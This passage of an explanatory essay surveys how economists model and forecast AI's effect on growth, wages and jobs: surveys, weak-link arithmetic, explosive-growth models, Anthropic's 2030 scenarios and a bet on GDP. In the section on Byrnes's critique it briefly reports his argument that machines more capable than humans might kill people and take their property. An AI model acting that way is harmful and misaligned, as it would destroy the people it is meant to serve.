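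Brynjolfsson and Korinek differ mainly in what they want people to do about AI. Both helped organise a public statement in July 2026, and each commented in the announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Brynjolfsson wanted AI "to complement humans rather than simply imitate them". Korinek warned that societies had decades to adapt to steam and electricity but might have only a few years to adapt to AI. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, people have almost nothing left to do that AI could complement. Brynjolfsson's aim makes most sense if AGI is still some way off, or if governments and companies can choose a different kind of AI. On this point he is closer to Acemoglu than to Korinek, although he and Acemoglu disagree about productivity.

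### Does economics make people worse at thinking about AI?

Some critics blame economists' training. The writer and filmmaker Charles Ferguson accused mainstream economists of tunnel vision in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It* (2026). The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed version of the charge in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025).

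Byrnes first objects to how economists apply the words "labour" and "capital" to AGI. He argues that they call it capital because it is not human and then unthinkingly treat it as a tool, although an AGI that can found companies, do research and learn new jobs behaves more like a worker than like an injection-moulding machine. An economics professor who commented on the post recognised this habit in colleagues and proposed distinguishing physical work from information processing instead.

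Not all of the best-known economists in this debate share this habit, though it may be common. Cowen had already written that AI was partly labour, partly capital and partly higher productivity, and that standard growth models would not give reliable answers about it. Korinek and Suh do call their machines capital, but the machines can replace a worker in any task, so calling them capital does not change the result.

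Byrnes also argues that the market for AGI could never settle at an equilibrium price. He reasons that more workers do not make labour less valuable in the long run, because there is always more to do, while mass production makes products cheaper. AGI would be both a worker and a product, so building more of it would make it cheaper without making it less useful, and people would build still more. A commenter replied that supply and demand can balance at every moment in an economy that keeps growing. Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy is an example, since its wages settle at a definite level while it grows 18 percent a year. Byrnes expects much faster growth. He thinks engineers, or AGIs, would design their way around any shortage, because intelligence can run on sugar, water and oxygen, as it does in a brain. The commenter doubted that they could do so quickly, because a redesign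 involves many steps that must happen in sequence.

Byrnes is close to Cowen on GDP. A cheap technology could change the world beyond recognition yet add little to measured growth if regulation kept the rest of the economy expensive. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue in the NBER volume that official statistics already miss much of what AI does. Half a point of growth could therefore accompany very large changes in how people live.

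His remaining argument is the hardest for economists to answer. They study trade that benefits both sides, but a species of machines more capable than humans might do better by killing people and taking what they own. Korinek and Suh's model, like growth models generally, assumes that owners keep their property, so it cannot show whether they would.

Byrnes later conceded that he had overdone the tone and might have written "worse" instead of "dumber". He also narrowed the charge to economists who have never considered AGI possible. He does not object to those who think it would change everything but do not expect it soon. He had criticised Acemoglu for assuming, without saying so clearly, that no new kind of AI would appear within ten years. Acemoglu has since said openly that AGI would change his estimate.

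### How many economists take it seriously

One online critic's April 2026 count of fewer than a dozen economists who took transformative AI seriously is clearly too low. The NBER volume alone has more than two dozen contributors, although they wrote about transformative AI because the editors had told them to assume it. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published scenarios for living standards that included slightly faster growth from AI, a technological singularity and human extinction. By April 2026 most economists still saw little sign of AI in employment figures but had begun to take the possibility of large job losses seriously, according to a *New York Times* article that the *Oman Observer* reprinted as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*.

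The July 2026 statement drew far more support. Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Agrawal and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They said this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time, and that economists, policymakers and technology leaders had to act now. More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and nearly 2,000 had signed within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Acemoglu, Cowen and Paul Krugman signed, as did Joseph Stiglitz, Korinek's former supervisor, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*.

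The statement shows that prominent economists are paying attention to AI, but not that they agree about growth. Its "may" and "could" are consistent with both Cowen's half a point and Korinek and Suh's 18 percent. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected to the demand for action, saying policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Acemoglu defended steering AI, arguing that the pursuit of AGI was in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

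### What economists forecast

Cunningham's collection contains fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Twelve are at or below 2.8 points. The other two are Korinek and Suh's 18 percent and the 30 percent in a model from the research group Epoch AI, whose lead developer, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally expect such growth within ten years. The estimates cover different countries and measure different things, and the 18 percent is a total growth rate, not an addition. The agreement among the twelve lower estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several use Acemoglu's method or his figure for the share of tasks worth automating.

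*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), gives a better picture of opinion. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists and three other groups to forecast US growth, once using their own expectations about AI and again assuming rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. The table gives the median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

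| Group | Late 2020s, own expectations | Late 2020s, rapid AI progress | Late 2040s, own expectations | Late 2040s, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Forecasters with a proven record | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The median economist expects the same 2.5 percent growth as Cowen, even though economists on average gave a 47 percent chance to moderate AI progress and 14 percent to rapid progress. They were much less sure what rapid progress would do, and the median economist's 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s in that case ran from 1 to 7 percent. Economists are also divided on jobs. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 economists, cited in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), half expected no net change, five expected losses and three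 gains.

Cunningham had argued that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. But Karger and colleagues found that differences over what very capable AI would do to the economy explained more of their respondents' disagreement about long-run growth than differences over the pace of AI progress did. Cunningham's account still fits the published models fairly well, since Acemoglu and Korinek assume very different kinds of AI, but it does not explain why economists who imagine the same AI expect such different growth.

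The researchers invited 4,866 experts, but only two of the 69 economists who took part came from their list of well-known names. Participants were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. The rapid scenario falls short of AGI in Korinek and Suh's sense, because people remain better at some tasks and adoption may lag, so the economists' 3.5 percent is not an estimate for the scenario in which Korinek and Suh get 18 percent.

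The economists who expected modest growth most often cited slow and uneven adoption, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Some, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs. These economists had thought about very capable AI, so Byrnes's narrower charge does not apply to them, though his broader complaint may. Electricity took decades to spread partly because people had to redesign factories around it, but an AI able to do most human work could do much of the redesigning itself.

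## Bottlenecks, the 2026 scenarios and a bet on growth

Charles Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford, explains in the 2026 essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* why growth might speed up only slowly even if firms adopted AI overnight, without the decades of rebuilding that electricity required. He argues that the tasks people still do are weak links, which limit how much the automated tasks are worth. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to do the work that surrounds instant calculations such as inverting a matrix.

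Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, which has been roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years.

### The arithmetic of weak links

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, with one worker on each. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, as in both 2024 papers, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. The scarcest tasks largely determine this mean.

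Now AI makes 20 of the tasks free and unlimited, so their reciprocals drop to zero. The 100 workers spread out over the other 80 tasks, which raises the amount of each from 1 to 1.25, and

output = 1 / (0.80 × 0.80) = 1.56

If a share s of tasks becomes free, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s)² times its old level. If the displaced workers find no other work, the limit is only 1/(1 − s).

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the other tasks |
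|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |

An AI that did half of all work for free would therefore quadruple output, but only once. That works out to growth of 2.8 percent a year if spread over fifty years, or 7.2 percent a year over twenty.

How fast the limit on output rises depends on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks. If the share shrinks by 1 percent a year, the limit rises by about 2 percent a year, which is ordinary growth. If it shrinks by 10 percent a year, the limit rises by 23 percent. In a 2025 simulation, Epoch AI found that growth could exceed 20 percent a year once AI had automated only 30 percent of tasks. Weak links allow growth that fast, but only briefly unless automation continues. At an elasticity of 0.5, making 30 percent of tasks free can only double output, and growth of 20 percent a year would reach that limit in about four years.

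In "Past Automation and Future A.I.", Jones and Christopher Tonetti measured how much automation had contributed to past growth and projected it forward. They found that output in 2040 would be only 4 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, according to the essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. The essay praises the measurement but says it probably won't persuade AI optimists, because nothing in the model is specific to AI and a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. Jones and Tonetti also include a version in which AI breaks with the past, but they base its speed on the computer sector, where automation has been unusually fast. An optimist would expect AI to be faster still.

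### When automated research makes growth explode

Jones's argument still allows for explosive growth if AI also automates research, because automation could then keep speeding itself up. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, worked out when this happens.

Growth explodes only if each round of technological improvement is bigger than the last, and this is hard to achieve because ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate for the whole economy that implies 10 percent more research eventually improves technology by only about 3 percent. Suppose machines do the research, so that 3 percent better technology means 3 percent more research. The next round then improves technology by about 1 percent and the one after that by about 0.3 percent, so the process fades.

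Davidson and colleagues identify two feedback loops that can make up the difference. The technological loop runs between fields of research. Better software, for instance, could help design better chips, which can run more software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, in the strict sense, if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas.

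In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, a singularity arrives within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors. Five percent is low, but the result assumes that software research is fully automated, and the six years depend on the trends continuing. They also found that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This fits the arithmetic above, because weak links set a limit at any given moment and fast automation keeps raising it.

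### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) then built a model that turns different expectations about AI into paths for the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published their paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, in September. Anthropic credits the model to its own economics team in the interactive version, *What will our economic future look like?*, and names Korinek and Jones among the developers. As an AI company, Anthropic has a stake in how large people expect the effects of AI to be. Still, the paper's range extends down to an effect about as small as Acemoglu's estimate, and Acemoglu and Ben Moll, another critic of high growth forecasts, commented on a draft.

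The model separates the 62 percent of workers in cognitive occupations, whose work AI can affect, from builders, electricians and others whose work it can't. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs have to look for new ones, often in unfamiliar occupations, which raises unemployment. The table gives the main assumptions and results for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
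| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
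| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

To a first approximation, the gain in TFP follows from the same theorem that Acemoglu used. In the modest scenario it is

0.60 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0072, or 0.7 percent

where 0.60 is the labour share and 0.30 is the logarithm of a 35 percent gain. Acemoglu's figure was 0.66 percent. The GDP gain of 1.6 percent also matches the top of his range, though his estimates cover ten years and this one ends in 2030.

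Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios and find similar growth but different wages. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages collapse because machines can do everything. In the extreme scenario, people outside the cognitive occupations become scarce and earn 34 percent more than they would without AI, while cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less and 18 percent of them are unemployed. Capable robots would presumably take away the scarce workers' advantage. The model doesn't include such robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

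TFP rises by only 13 percent in the extreme scenario. Much of the rest of the 32 percent GDP gain comes from investment, which leaves the capital stock 56 percent larger than without AI. Wages depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, which is uncertain. If capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns as the scenario assumes, GDP rises 21 percent and the average wage ends up 9 percent lower than without AI. If investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, GDP rises 43 percent and the average wage rises 30 percent.

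Alex Tabarrok, who writes Marginal Revolution with Cowen (and is not the Maxwell Tabarrok who criticised Acemoglu), stressed a different result. Even in the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Labour gets 45.2 percent of an economy 1.324 times as large, and

0.452 × 1.324 = 0.60

which was labour's share to begin with. All of the extra output goes to owners of capital, whose income rises by 81 percent. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore the cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They add that no society has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

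AI has a tiny effect on research in this model, raising the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research, so research spending grows only in proportion to GDP, and better ideas do not lead to further automation. Any self-improvement by AI is already included in the assumed gain per task. The model therefore cannot produce the explosion that Korinek found with Davidson, and the paper describes its research effect as "likely a lower bound". More than one reviewer told Anthropic that the model might understate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

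Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Some reviewers considered the extreme one a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understated what the data already showed. In August 2026 the researchers surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and ran the answers of the 3,259 who had completed every question through the model. The median result, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, was close to the substantial scenario, which falls between the modest and extreme ones.

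### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Ben Moll, of the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind, expect explosive growth in AI's capabilities but not in GDP. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. That is still about twice the 2.5 percent that the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected.

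Moll and Imas ask readers to think first about how rich people will be, and then to work out the growth rate. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year makes people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but enormous results don't make a model wrong, and they agree that standard theory allows such results. An undergraduate growth model produces explosive growth from innocuous-looking numbers, because labour stops being a bottleneck when machines replace workers. Moll and Imas argue that explosive growth requires five assumptions, all of which must hold in practice.

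A single year of double-digit growth requires fast automation, but not automation of the whole economy. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent without the automation of any physical work. The share of all work done with AI still has to rise from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 30 percent at the start of 2030, about a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. The best argument that automation could spread quickly and widely is that AI could do much of the work of spreading itself. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI capable of cognitive work could soon do physical work as well, because the machinery it needs is relatively easy to build. Using American data on what each industry buys from the others, it calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. The calculation does not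 show how soon such an economy could exist.

People must also keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Otherwise, as in the cost disease that Cowen cites, spending shifts to messy jobs, human contact and scarce physical inputs, and producing more of the automated goods adds little to GDP. Davidson and colleagues' finding about fast automation is the strongest answer to this objection, but it does not apply to land or to services that people want only from other people.

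For output to grow, someone also has to buy it, and firms have to invest in producing it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates the danger of weak demand with an economy that makes only fish and coconuts. Machines could produce 10,000 units, but the workers they replaced have no income and the owners want only 200 units, so most of the machines stand idle. Real owners might want new products, and governments could tax owners and give the money to workers. Investment is the harder problem. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth requires households to invest more than half of output. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania gets annual growth of 11.7 or 2.2 percent from his automation model, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

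Moll and Imas point out that theories of explosive growth also assume AI-driven cyberattacks will not destroy economic value. But a single attack lowers output once, and growth can resume from the lower level. Cyberattacks would hold growth down for years only if the damage kept getting worse.

Their remaining assumption is that technology grows explosively because AI automates research. Davidson and colleagues describe how it could, but fast growth is possible without it. Korinek and Suh get 18 percent growth with technology fixed, and growth reaches 15 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario with hardly any more ideas than without AI. So a few years of double-digit growth would not require all five assumptions to hold. Anthropic does say, however, that its extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, so AI research would have to speed up even if other research did not.

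### The bet

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that he proposed the bet on X on 14 August 2026 and that the philosopher William MacAskill accepted after two days of negotiating terms. MacAskill wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The peak is the highest level reached at any time up to a year before that quarter, so a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count as persons, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.

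MacAskill put up $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, both adjusted for inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the money to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill's side, each staking $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

At odds of 4 to 1, Moll's side of the bet with MacAskill is attractive to anyone who puts the chance below 20 percent, so taking it commits him to much less than "extremely unlikely". He would also win if growth peaked at 12 percent, although that would contradict what he and Imas wrote. He would lose in 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Their growth figure of 15.4 percent is measured in logarithms and corresponds to about 16 percent per person in the terms of the bet.

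### Productivity so far

AI has barely shown up in American productivity statistics. In their Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues found only a small effect. Bank of America's economists put it at 0.1 percent in May 2026 but expected the eventual boom to be as much as ten times larger, according to Fortune (2026).

Brynjolfsson's work on the "productivity J-curve" offers a more hopeful reading. Firms that adopt a major new technology first spend time and money on training people and reorganising. Statisticians count the cost but mostly miss the know-how it creates, so measured productivity dips. Later the know-how raises output, and productivity climbs. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, note that AI investment has surged since late 2022 while TFP growth has stayed close to its historical average, and consider this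 consistent with the early part of the curve. They also find that since 2023 bank credit for investment has grown about 6 percent more for firms in industries supplying the AI build-out than for other borrowers, even though their interest rates rose more. This confirms the investment boom but doesn't show whether it will pay off.

The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it includes the huge spending on equipment, and understate the wider benefits. Firms often record the cost of training models and preparing data as a running expense, so this spending does not appear as investment.

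The J-curve is hard to refute at this stage because a disappointing technology would also produce flat productivity. Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply that any gains so far would be small. With AI doing 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026, the formula for TFP gives a total gain of 0.25 percent in the modest scenario and just under 0.4 percent in the extreme one. Almost all the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027.
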